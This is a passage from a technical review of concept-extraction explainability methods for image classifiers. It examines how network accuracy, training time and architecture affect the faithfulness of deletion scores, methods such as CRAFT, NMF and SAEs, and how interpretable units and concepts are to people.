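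*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how the spread of contributions across features affects deletion scores. Two linear models each output 1.0 for the same input with four features. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. If the features are ranked perfectly, the deletion scores are 0.75 and 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer features.

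The spread of importance across concepts probably doesn't explain the CRAFT results. With a perfect ranking and no negative contributions, the factor lies between (N + 1)/2N and 1. For CRAFT's usual 25 concepts, the range is 0.52 to 1, so concentrating all the importance on one concept could at most roughly double the score. CRAFT's complexity also hardly changed during training, which suggests the spread didn't change much either.

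Three possible causes of a higher deletion score remain: the logit is larger, the concepts recover more of it, or the concepts are ranked better. A larger logit would raise the score without making the explanation more faithful.

According to Kumar and Ahuja, CRAFT's original deletion test used the class logit, while Göller and colleagues describe their score only as a change in the prediction. If they used probabilities, the problem remains, because a class's probability cannot fall by more than its starting value.

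The classifier's original accuracy also limits the remove and retrain score, if that score measures lost accuracy. With 80 classes, a classifier that is 10 percent accurate can lose only about 9 percentage points before it does no better than random guessing, while one that is 80 percent accurate can lose about 79.

Göller and colleagues don't report how confident their checkpoints were, so this argument about the metrics is unconfirmed for their networks. Their results offer it some support, because Faithfulness Correlation, which doesn't change when every effect in the network grows by the same factor, showed no consistent trend with accuracy. But Edin and colleagues suspect that correlation measures have trouble when features interact, so Faithfulness Correlation might not have detected a real improvement.

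Higher confidence doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because VGG16 also became more accurate, and presumably more confident, yet its deletion scores stayed flat. If its maximum possible score rose while its actual score didn't, CRAFT captured a shrinking share of that maximum. VGG16's three-layer head may be part of the reason, since the effect of removing one concept there depends on which others remain.

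### Testing for the effect of confidence

Edin and colleagues measured how much these ceilings vary, using twelve language models and heatmap-style explanations of text. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible deletion score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. They recommend correcting for this difference even when two models differ only in their random seed.

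Their correction rescales each score by the worst and best scores that any ranking could achieve on the same model and input:

(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The correction often changed which model's explanations appeared more faithful, but it barely changed the ranking of explanation methods within a model. Models still differed after the correction. On longer reviews, the best explanation method scored 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another.

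Applying this correction to CRAFT would take little compute. There are too many orders of 25 concepts to try them all, but Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a search that keeps only the few best partial orders at each step. Keeping five would mean running only the classifier's head, about 3,000 times per picture. For ResNet-50's single-layer head, sorting the concepts by their contributions gives both limits of the logit score exactly. However, the corrected score would measure how well the concepts are ranked, not whether they cover what the classifier uses.

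Another way to isolate confidence is to change it while holding accuracy fixed. Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, did this for heatmaps, with VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet classifiers on three image datasets. One technique they used, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's logits by a single number so that its confidence better matches its accuracy, without changing the predicted classes. For a VGG16 with 68 percent accuracy, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.20 to 0.04.

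The heatmaps changed, and the deletion scores improved most for two methods that use only the network's output scores. Scafarto and colleagues divided each deletion curve by its starting value, so a difference in starting value can't explain the improvement. As a check, they also deleted pixels in random order and got similar curves before and after calibration. Confidence can therefore affect some explanations as well as the scale on which a test measures them.

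CRAFT should be easier to test in this way. Its concepts come from the activations, which temperature scaling doesn't change. Its importances are shares of the variation in the logit, and dividing every logit by the same number doesn't affect those shares. Rescaling the 90 checkpoints to equal average confidence would keep the concepts, their ranking and the accuracy the same, so any change in the deletion scores would come from confidence alone.

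### Accuracy and training time

Within a training run, accuracy and the number of epochs mostly rise together, so comparing checkpoints can't show which one affects the explanations. Göller and colleagues cite a study by Terzieva and colleagues in which heatmaps stabilized only some time after accuracy did. If concept explanations behave similarly, two checkpoints with equal accuracy could have explanations of different quality. Separating the two effects would require networks that reach the same accuracy after different amounts of training, for example because some were trained on fewer pictures.

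In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) found a hint that accuracy matters separately from training time. They compute a concept vector from labelled pictures by subtracting the average activation of all the pictures from that of the concept pictures. This was about 46 times faster on average than training a linear classifier, so they could recompute the vectors for various textures after every epoch of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

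As the network's test accuracy rose, the vectors got better at separating pictures of a texture from random pictures. Both kinds of accuracy jumped when the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, fell to a tenth of its value. Training time alone doesn't explain the jumps, because it increased steadily, but the change in learning rate could have affected both accuracies without one causing the other. A texture that is easy to separate in the activations may also have no effect on the class score, so these results concern what the network represents rather than how faithful an explanation of its decisions would be.

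### Finished networks of different accuracy

Comparing fully trained networks avoids the problem of half-trained checkpoints. *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 pretrained networks from the ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin families (Swin is a vision transformer that mostly limits attention to small windows of the picture). The researchers described each picture by how strongly its activations matched each concept in a list, set the weakest matches to zero, and trained a new linear classifier on the rest. Their measure is the new classifier's accuracy divided by the original network's, averaged over different numbers of remaining concepts.

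More accurate networks generally kept a larger share of their accuracy, most clearly within a family. Shen and colleagues give these figures for ImageNet.

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy from concepts (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 80.58 | 78.50 | 97.42 |
| Swin-T | 81.46 | 78.72 | 96.63 |
| Swin-S | 83.14 | 81.09 | 97.53 |
| Swin-B | 83.61 | 81.88 | 97.93 |
| ViT-L | 87.99 | 86.85 | 98.70 |

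The loss in percentage points also shrinks, from 2.74 for Swin-T to 1.73 for Swin-B, so the pattern isn't just a result of dividing by a higher original accuracy. The relationship is less consistent across families. Swin-T is more accurate than ViT-B but keeps a smaller share of its accuracy. Within a family, the more accurate networks are also larger, so size could be the cause.

Shen and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B through training. The share kept was high at the start, simply because the original network and the concept classifier both performed badly. It rose with accuracy mainly later in training.

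Making concept explanations more faithful may also improve a classifier's accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.66 to 77.36 percent after fine-tuning with an added objective that rewards correct predictions from a small set of learned directions. Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B gained half a percentage point or less.

These results show that the activations of more accurate networks lose less class information when rewritten as concepts. This makes a faithful explanation easier to achieve, but it doesn't establish faithfulness. The new classifier learns from the true labels, so it can use the concepts in ways that the original head never did. The explanation could still assign the wrong importances to the concepts.

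More accurate networks can have less faithful explanations when faithfulness is measured by deletion. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, the order of the trained networks by accuracy was the reverse of their order by the faithfulness of their wafer-defect heatmaps. However, the heatmap method also varied with the network, so it may account for some of the difference in faithfulness.

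### The concepts change along with the accuracy

Göller and colleagues ran CRAFT separately on each checkpoint, so the explanations of a classifier with 10 percent accuracy and one with 80 percent accuracy may contain different concepts. Several studies have tracked how concepts change between checkpoints in other networks.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, reaching 72.55 percent accuracy, and fitted sparse autoencoders to its layers at many points during training. They called a concept class-specific if its activation for one class was more than twice that for any other. After the first epoch, 70 of 825 active concepts (8 percent) were class-specific. The share rose to 27 percent after 100 epochs and 33 percent after 300.

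This could raise deletion scores, because removing a concept that belongs mainly to one class should take away much of that class's score. The explanation would then describe a real change in how the network decides. But Järve and colleagues didn't test how removing a concept affects class scores, and their network and extraction method both differ from those in the CRAFT study.

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) followed more than 10,000 features of an ImageNet classifier and measured how much computation the network needs to produce each one. Complex features tended to appear later in training than simple ones. The features that mattered most to the classifier's decisions became simpler during training, meaning that they became available at earlier layers. An explanation made late in training can therefore include concepts that didn't exist earlier,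 and its most important concepts may be ones the network now computes more directly.

Even a single unit can change meaning during training. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) examined a version of CLIP trained to activate only a few of its features for each input, at five points from 1 to 100 percent of training. Some features came to stand for completely different concepts. Features were also active about ten times as often at 1 percent as at the end, so an explanation with a fixed number of concepts would leave out more of what was active in the early network. A deletion score could therefore rise between two checkpoints because the later explanation covers more of the active features, even if the concepts were ranked equally well at both.

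## Which structural features of a network change what can be extracted?

Göller and colleagues rank their three networks by structural complexity, from VGG16 through ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-Tiny, and suggest that limits in VGG16's architecture kept its deletion scores flat. An extraction method works only with the backbone's activations and the head that uses them, so it is more useful to compare networks by the sign, layout and number of those activations, and by the operations between them and the class score.

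For pictures of standard size, the networks differ as follows at the end of the backbone.

| Network | Sign of activations | Layout | Channels | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Non-negative | 7 × 7 grid | 512 | Three dense layers |
| ResNet-50 | Non-negative | 7 × 7 grid | 2,048 | Pooling, one layer of weights |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Mixed | 7 × 7 grid | 768 | Pooling, normalization, one layer of weights |
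| ViT-B/16 | Mixed | 196 patches and a class token | 768 | Normalization, one layer of weights |

The class token is an extra vector that doesn't belong to any patch. It collects information from all the patches, and the head uses it to compute the scores.

### Negative activations rule out NMF

NMF suits networks that end in ReLU, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) links this partly to the pattern of zeros that ReLU produces. NMF can't represent negative activations, so ICE and CRAFT, which use NMF, couldn't run on the ViT that Kumar and Ahuja tested. The documentation for *CRAFT* warns users about this restriction, and *FACE*, a newer NMF method, shares it.

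Other ways of finding concepts don't have this problem. TCAV works on all these networks because a linear classifier can separate activations of either sign. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* computes TCAV vectors on ConvNeXt, ResNet-50-V2, InceptionV3 and VGG-16. It gives only averages over the four networks and two layers of each, so the effect of the network can't be separated from that of the layer. With real photographs, the TCAV score of "steeple" for the class "church" averaged 0.995, with a standard deviation of 0.011. The score of "water" for the class "beer glass" averaged 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.45. A TCAV score lies between 0 and 1, so a spread that wide means the score was near 0 for some combinations of network and layer and near 1 for others.

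### Applying NMF to ConvNeXt

Using NMF on ConvNeXt requires changing either the activations or the method. Suppose an image has the activation h = (3, −2) and the class weights are (1, −1), so the logit is 5. These changes have different side effects, even if the factorization is perfect.

| Change | Values to factorize | Logit from the concepts | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative values to zero | (3, 0) | 3 | The negative channel's contribution of 2 is lost |
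| Add 2 to the second channel, subtract it after rebuilding | (3, 0) | 3 | The subtraction adds 2, even with every concept deleted |
| Split each channel into a positive and a negative part | (3, 0, 0, 2) | 5 | Twice as many channels |
| Allow negative entries in the concept vectors | (3, −2) | 5 | Concepts can cancel each other |

The last option, Semi-NMF, keeps the concept amounts non-negative but allows negative values in the concept vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that preprocessing the activations to suit ordinary NMF may distort their structure, and describes Semi-NMF as the usual substitute. A related method, Convex-NMF, builds each concept vector from actual activations.

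Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF both lose a lot of detail. In their work on archetypal SAEs, Fel and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 2,000 concepts to DINOv2, whose activations also have mixed signs. Semi-NMF explained 67 percent of the variation in the activations and Convex-NMF 55 percent, compared with 90 percent for an SAE that keeps only the largest concept amounts. But the NMF variants were much more consistent between runs, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.93 between matched concepts, against 0.54 for the SAE.

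These changes can bias a comparison between networks. Using NMF on ResNet-50 and Semi-NMF on ConvNeXt would give ConvNeXt an advantage in activation reconstruction that came from the method. Semi-NMF allows every solution that NMF allows, so for the same activations and number of concepts, its best fit is at least as good. Setting negative values to zero instead would remove information only from ConvNeXt and give its head activations unlike those it was trained on.

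Running Semi-NMF on every network would make the comparison fair, and also running ordinary NMF on ResNet-50 would show how much the change of method affects the results. Göller and colleagues could check their ConvNeXt results this way.

### Grids and tokens

With a convolutional network, the user can factorize the vectors at each grid position or their average. With a ViT, they can factorize the patch vectors or the class token. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, applied NMF to pooled ResNet activations and Semi-NMF to ViT class tokens. Because a class token has no position and can't show where in a picture a concept occurs, they cut the pictures into patches and ran each one through the network separately, as CRAFT does with its crops.

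Each patch vector has a position, but attention can add information from elsewhere in the image. Fel and colleagues found a DINOv2 concept that was active on barbers but not on their clients. A patch showing part of a shirt wouldn't be enough to distinguish a barber from a client, so the vector must also reflect the surrounding scene.

This makes concepts harder to display. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that most methods illustrate a concept with the images or patches that activate it most. These examples work if the concept is confined to one place, but they can mislead when the cause of the activation lies outside the patch.

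Not every transformer concept is spread out like this. *SALVE* (2025) used the same SAE procedure on ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 and found class-specific concepts in both. In the ViT examples, one concept's heatmap covered a church building and another's covered a springer spaniel. These examples show that attention doesn't prevent such concepts, but two are too few to show how common they are.

The layout also changes how much data an SAE is trained on. In one pass through ImageNet, Fel and colleagues got over 60 million vectors from ConvNeXt's 7 × 7 grid and over 250 million from DINOv2's 14 × 14 patches. For the same number of passes, the DINOv2 SAE is therefore trained on about four times as many vectors.

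### Between the concepts and the class score

*CRAFT*'s documentation strongly recommends cutting a network before global average pooling. The cut keeps each concept's location and costs nothing in accuracy, because averaging the rebuilt activations gives the same result as averaging the concept amounts first:

(1/J) Σ_j Σ_k u_{j,k} v_k = Σ_k ū_k v_k

Here J is the number of grid positions, u_{j,k} is the amount of concept k at position j, ū_k is its average over the grid, and v_k is the concept vector.

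Pooling keeps the concepts' contributions separate, but dense layers with ReLUs between them make concepts interact. Suppose part of VGG16's head computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the amounts of two concepts. If both are 1, the result is 1. Removing either one reduces the result to 0, so each appears to account for the full score, and their importances add up to 2. Measures such as the total Sobol index can detect this interaction, but a single number per concept can't describe it.

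ConvNeXt's head can hide the effect of deleting a concept because it normalizes each activation vector between pooling and the last layer of weights. It subtracts the vector's average over the channels and divides by the standard deviation, which scales up whatever remains after a deletion. For example, (4, 0) and (1, 0) both become (1, −1), so deleting a concept that supplied three quarters of (4, 0) would leave the logit unchanged.

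Cutting after the normalization would leave a simple linear head. But the normalized values average zero across the channels before a learned scale and offset are applied, so nearly every vector has negative entries, which again rules out NMF. An SAE or Semi-NMF could still work with this cut.

### The number of channels

Fel and colleagues usually extract five concepts per channel, so they extract more from wider layers. This gives 3,840 concepts for DINOv2 and 10,240 for a larger version of ConvNeXt with 2,048 channels. They also tested fixed numbers of concepts, using a score they call plausibility. To compute it, they find the concept vector closest in direction to each class's weights, then average the cosine similarities over the classes.

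The results depended heavily on the dictionary size and the type of SAE. The archetypal SAE in this table is a relaxed version whose concept vectors stay close to weighted averages of real activations.

| Network | Standard SAE, 512 concepts | Standard SAE, 32,000 concepts | Archetypal SAE, 512 concepts | Archetypal SAE, 32,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
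| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| ViT | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With 512 concepts, the archetypal SAE scored about five times as high on ResNet-50 as on ConvNeXt, but most of this gap disappeared with 32,000 concepts. A study that tested only one dictionary size could therefore have reported either a large or a small effect of architecture. Width doesn't explain the gap, because both networks have 2,048 channels. Normalization might explain it if the activations were taken before the normalization step, because the class weights would then apply to rescaled channels.

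The score expected by chance is lower in wider networks. Among 32,000 random vectors, the best match for a given direction has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 in a space of 768 channels and 0.09 in one of 2,048. The standard SAE's score of 0.17 on ConvNeXt is therefore less than twice the chance level. Kumar and Ahuja add that plausibility is based only on the best match for each class and doesn't translate into an error in the output.

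### Shortcuts

Residual connections limit where a network can be cut. Inside a block, the shortcut carries part of the information around the layers, so after a cut there the head would need both the activations at the cut and the shortcut's values. The natural place to cut is after the addition at the end of a block. Göller and colleagues' rule is to cut "after the last convolutional layer". For ResNet-50, this has to mean after the addition in the last block, because directly after the convolution the values can still be negative and the shortcut hasn't yet rejoined.

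We don't know whether shortcuts make concepts easier to extract. ResNet-50 has them and VGG16 doesn't, but ResNet-50 also has four times as many final channels and a much simpler head. Comparing the two 34-layer networks from He et al., one with shortcuts and one without, would be a better test. Their ImageNet errors differed by 3.5 percentage points, so a researcher would also need to match their accuracy, perhaps by using an earlier checkpoint of the better one.

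### One task, three convolutional networks

Kumar and Ahuja provide the most direct comparison of extraction methods across architectures. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, VGG11 (a shallower VGG) and InceptionV3 (a convolutional network that applies filters of several sizes in parallel) on Caltech-101 and extracted five concepts per class. They scored the explanations with SURF, which predicts the classifier's logits from the concepts and their importances.

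The table includes MCD, a method that represents each concept by several directions instead of one. Lower probability error is better. Agreement is the percentage of pictures for which the surrogate and the classifier predict the same class.

| Method | ResNet-50 error | VGG11 error | InceptionV3 error | ResNet-50 agreement | VGG11 agreement | InceptionV3 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
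| SAE | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.226 | 99.2% | 62.4% | 72.0% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 0.738 | 0.327 | 99.4% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.595 | 98.9% | 93.7% | 50.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.652 | 90.6% | 51.0% | 8.4% |

No method was faithful on any of the three. Even the lowest probability error, the SAE's on ResNet-50, was about 0.2.

The order of the architectures also varies with the method and the metric. By probability error, the SAE did best on ResNet-50, while the other three methods did best on InceptionV3. For ICE and CRAFT, ranking the networks by agreement exactly reverses their order by probability error. The SAE's order also changes if one measures how well the surrogate ranks all 101 classes. This rank correlation, which differences in logit scale can't affect, was 0.77 on InceptionV3, 0.50 on VGG11 and 0.37 on ResNet-50.

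CRAFT's results suggest why the two measures disagree. A surrogate can rank the right class first while spreading its probability almost evenly over all 101 classes. Its error is then close to the classifier's confidence. On ResNet-50, CRAFT's surrogate predicted the right class nine times out of ten, but its error of 0.878 was almost the same as the 0.883 for an explanation made of random vectors and importances. If InceptionV3 is less confident, a surrogate with nearly even probabilities would have a lower error there without explaining anything better. Kumar and Ahuja don't give the error of random explanations for the other two networks, so those networks' scores can't be corrected for this.

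The structural features in the previous sections don't explain the pattern either. InceptionV3 and ResNet-50 both end in non-negative activations with 2,048 channels, followed by pooling and one layer of weights, but ICE's agreement was 98.9 percent on one and 50.3 percent on the other. The difference could come from the rest of the architecture, the pretraining or the fine-tuning, which the benchmark didn't vary separately.

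VGG11 is harder to compare because SURF replaces only the last layer of weights. In VGG11, this layer takes its input from a dense layer with 4,096 outputs, which has no spatial grid. Göller and colleagues cut VGG16 before its dense layers, so the two studies' VGG results describe different parts of the network and neither confirms the other.

Kumar and Ahuja attribute the poor scores mainly to the methods. ICE, CRAFT and MCD fit each class's concepts only to pictures of that class, but SURF also uses those concepts to predict the class's logit for pictures of all the other classes. MCD can describe more of the activation because each of its concepts has several directions. The SAE shares one dictionary of 505 concepts among all classes. The methods differ in these ways on every network, which fits with the SAE having the lowest probability error on all three networks.

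Extracting more concepts doesn't necessarily help. On ResNet-50, ICE and CRAFT improved only slightly or got worse with more concepts, while MCD improved steadily before leveling off. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated.

ICE's logit error on ResNet-50 was 3.33 in this benchmark, compared with 359 in the earlier test by Kumar and colleagues. The earlier test used a ResNet-50 without pooling and an older version of SURF. The newer version uses each method's own concept amounts, so it no longer counts overlapping NMF vectors twice. The difference in error therefore reflects changes in the test rather than in the explanations.

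### Face attributes and age

Kumar and Ahuja also tested a MobileNetV2 and a ViT, but on different tasks, so their scores can't be added to the table. MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, predicted whether faces had attributes from a fixed list. Here MCD did better than the SAE, getting 96.6 percent of attributes correct against 81.9 percent. ICE got 76.1 percent and CRAFT 19.6 percent, which is far worse than guessing.

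CRAFT's concept amounts and importances are never negative, which probably explains this. A surrogate built from them can hardly ever produce the negative logit that means an attribute is absent, and most attributes are absent from most faces. This limitation has less effect when a classifier chooses one class out of many, because the choice depends only on the differences between logits.

The ViT estimated people's ages from photographs. Only two of the seven methods in the benchmark, the SAE and CDISCO, could run on it. ICE, CRAFT, MCD and a variant of MCD were incompatible with the network, and ConceptSHAP works only for classification. The SAE's surrogate differed from the ViT's estimate by 3.67 years on average, which is less than the ViT's own average error of 5.14 years. The surrogate from CDISCO, which finds concept vectors with a singular value decomposition, differed by 32.6 years.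 The SAE's result shows that concept extraction can work on a transformer, but not whether it works better or worse than on a convolutional network.

### Convolutional networks and transformers compared

Fel and colleagues tested every network with the same pictures and dictionary sizes. They made twelve sets of collages, with four objects from a known list in each collage, and gave each method as many concepts as there were objects. The score is how accurately the best single concept for each object detects whether that object is present.

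| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex-NMF | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.833 | 0.842 | 0.830 | 0.836 |
| Standard SAE | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.948 | 0.960 |

SigLIP is a vision transformer trained to match images with text. For each method in the table, the four networks score within 0.02 of one another, while the methods differ by as much as 0.2. On this task, the choice of method affects the score far more than the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer.

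The test is easier than it looks, though, because always answering "absent" is right 80 percent of the time if a set has 20 objects and each collage shows four. The test also uses pooled activations, which removes the difference between a grid and tokens that would matter for locating a concept.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested whether two networks contain the same concepts. They extracted ten concepts per class from one network, then trained a linear model on the other network's activations to predict the amount of each concept in an image. A high correlation between predicted and actual amounts means that the second network also represents the concept. As a check, they trained two ResNet-18s on bird pictures with added pink squares. The square predicted a class only in the first network's training data. As expected, when they predicted the first network's pink-square concept from the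 second network's activations, the correlation was near zero.

Across the pairs of networks compared, including ResNet-50 and a small ViT of roughly equal accuracy, most concepts had a correlation above 0.6, but some important ones had no good match. For example, ResNet-50 had a barbell concept that responded to hands lifting weights. The closest prediction from the ViT's activations responded too strongly to weight plates and gym equipment and too weakly to people.

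The ResNets also had more concepts that were unimportant and hard to predict from the other network. The extraction method may explain this difference, because Kondapaneni and colleagues used NMF to extract concepts from the ResNets and Semi-NMF for the ViTs. They acknowledge that reconstruction error varied between networks and may explain some of the similarity results. Running Semi-NMF on both architectures would show whether the difference remains.

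Even two transformers can contain different concepts. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained a shared dictionary on several networks and looked for concepts that were active mainly in one of them. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, had its own concepts for depth, perspective and corners. SigLIP had concepts that responded both to an object and to related writing, such as musical instruments and printed notes. Both networks are vision transformers, so their training probably accounts for much of this difference. Training could also explain differences between a convolutional network and a transformer, unless both learned from the same data with the same objective.

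## Are the concepts of stronger models easier for people to understand?

The concepts of stronger models are not generally easier for people to understand. In most comparisons since 2023, people understood the units or concepts of more accurate networks no better than those of less accurate ones, and in an automated comparison of 835 networks, the more accurate ones tended to score lower. The main exception is a human study in which people understood ResNet-50's concepts slightly better than those of the less accurate VGG16, but did about equally well with the two networks' single units. Most of the differences between networks are small, and some depend on how well people can do the test without understanding what they are shown.

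Human interpretability is separate from faithfulness, so these results don't contradict the deletion scores that rose with accuracy for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. People may easily recognize a concept that the classifier hardly uses.

### Matching units to labelled pictures

An early comparison of networks used labelled images instead of asking people about every unit. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a set of images labelled mostly pixel by pixel. They tested each unit against 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes.

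For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of grid positions. They enlarged the unit's grid to the size of the picture and kept the region above that level. The score compares this region, M, with the region labelled as the concept, L:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The numerator counts the pixels that the two regions share, and the denominator counts the pixels in either one, both summed over pictures. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04, a lenient threshold. For example, if a unit's regions cover 100,000 pixels in total, the concept's cover 300,000, and they share 20,000, the score is 20,000 / 380,000, or 0.053. The unit counts as a detector even though four fifths of its region lies outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks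 ranked.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for. ResNet-152 scored highest, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet (a convolutional network from 2014) and AlexNet (an older one with five convolutional layers). This ranking may not mean that stronger networks are easier to understand, because wider layers also tend to score higher. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units at the end of its backbone and AlexNet has 256, so ResNet-152 had eight times as many chances to match a new concept.

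The labels also limit what the method can find. To check it on an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, Bau and colleagues asked people whether a phrase described the pictures that most activated a unit. People accepted an earlier, human-written description for 59 percent of the units in the first layer and 76 percent in the fifth. Among those units, they accepted the method's label for 37 percent in the first layer and 71 percent in the fifth. The researchers attribute the first layer's poor result to Broden's small vocabulary of colors and textures, so a layer can score badly because Broden lacks the right words for it.

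In their most important experiment for the question of accuracy, they randomly rotated the activation space of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rest of the network can undo the rotation exactly, so its predictions and accuracy stay the same, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Two networks with identical accuracy can therefore have very different unit scores.

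### Asking people what a unit responds to

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants nine pictures that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Participants then chose which of two new pictures activates the unit more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two were versions of CLIP trained on 400 million pictures instead of the roughly one million in ImageNet. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units and analyzed the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

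People were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks weren't statistically significant. People did better with GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest network, than with either ConvNeXt or the vision transformer. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 percent but had no visible relationship with how often people were right.

Another version of the test replaced the natural examples with synthetic pictures generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. People did worse with these for every network tested, and their scores tended to fall as the network's accuracy rose. They did much better with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to a picture that fool a classifier) than with an ordinary ResNet-50, which has the same structure, so the difference comes from training.

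The study could easily have missed small differences. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect a gap of 10 percentage points between two networks, the smallest gap they considered practically important. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from scale than against a benefit of three or four points.

Layer position clearly mattered in only two of the nine networks, the CLIP ResNet and the CLIP vision transformer, where people understood later layers better. The relationship was much weaker when the same two architectures were trained on ImageNet. This again suggests that the difference comes from training rather than architecture, though CLIP differs from the ImageNet networks in both its data and its objective.

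A score of 80 percent also overstates how well people understood the units. The two new pictures came from the extremes of each unit's activations. When the researchers repeated the test for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme pictures, starting at the 99th percentile, scores dropped sharply. Units that people understood well in the easy test weren't reliably understandable in the harder ones. People could often recognize what a unit responded to most strongly without being able to predict its response to more ordinary pictures.

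### An automated score for 835 networks

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new pictures. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a picture and a set of examples, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

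p = σ(α [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to a small part of the human data. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such choices for the same unit.

The automated and human averages had a correlation of 0.98 across the networks in the 2023 study. For single units, the correlation was 0.80, and the researchers estimated that noise in the human scores limited it to at most 0.82. They also used the automated method to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, then ran the human test on them. People did best on the units with high automated scores and worst on those with low scores.

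Because they didn't have to pay participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Nearly all the networks had units that scored around 0.95, so the averages differed mainly because some networks had more units that were hard to understand.

More accurate networks scored lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5 to −0.6. Accuracy therefore accounts for about a quarter to a third of the variation between networks. Many of the 835 networks are variants of the same designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 835 unrelated networks would.

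The researchers saw the same pattern within one training run. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and scored its units after each one. The average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined while accuracy kept rising. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize. This fits evidence from other networks that complex features tend to appear later in training. As with the CRAFT checkpoints, accuracy and training time rose together, so the run can't show which of them matters.

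Later layers generally scored higher, but the average started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose through most of the rest and fell again in the last tenth. For convolutional and fully connected layers, the correlation between depth and score was 0.85, but the researchers calculated it from 30 group averages, which hide the variation between individual layers. Depth therefore predicts a single layer's score much less well than 0.85 suggests. Wider layers also scored higher, but later layers are often wider, and the analysis doesn't separate the two effects.

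### Single units and extracted concepts

All the results so far concern single units, whereas ICE, CRAFT and SAEs explain a classifier through directions that can combine many units. The difference matters because a network may represent more concepts than it has units. It then has to spread concepts over several units, and one unit may respond to unrelated things, which is called superposition. A network with more superposition will do badly in a test of single units, even if an extraction method can separate its concepts.

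In an extreme case, rotating AlexNet's activations made its units much harder to label, but an SAE with a dictionary rotated in the same way could in principle recover exactly the same concepts.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units with CRAFT concepts in ResNet-50 and VGG16, using 80 units from each network. For each unit, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most, extracted ten concepts from the activations of its layer, and kept the one that was most often the strongest in those pictures. Participants did much the same task as in the 2023 study, with one group seeing units and another seeing concepts.

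The researchers noticed that people could sometimes find the answer without recognizing the pattern. For example, if the weakly activating examples all show monkeys and one of the new pictures shows a monkey, the other picture is probably correct. So in a second version of the test, the researchers chose weakly activating examples that showed the same kinds of things as the strongly activating ones.

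| Test | Correct for units | Correct for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original examples | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched examples | 76.2% | 85.1% |
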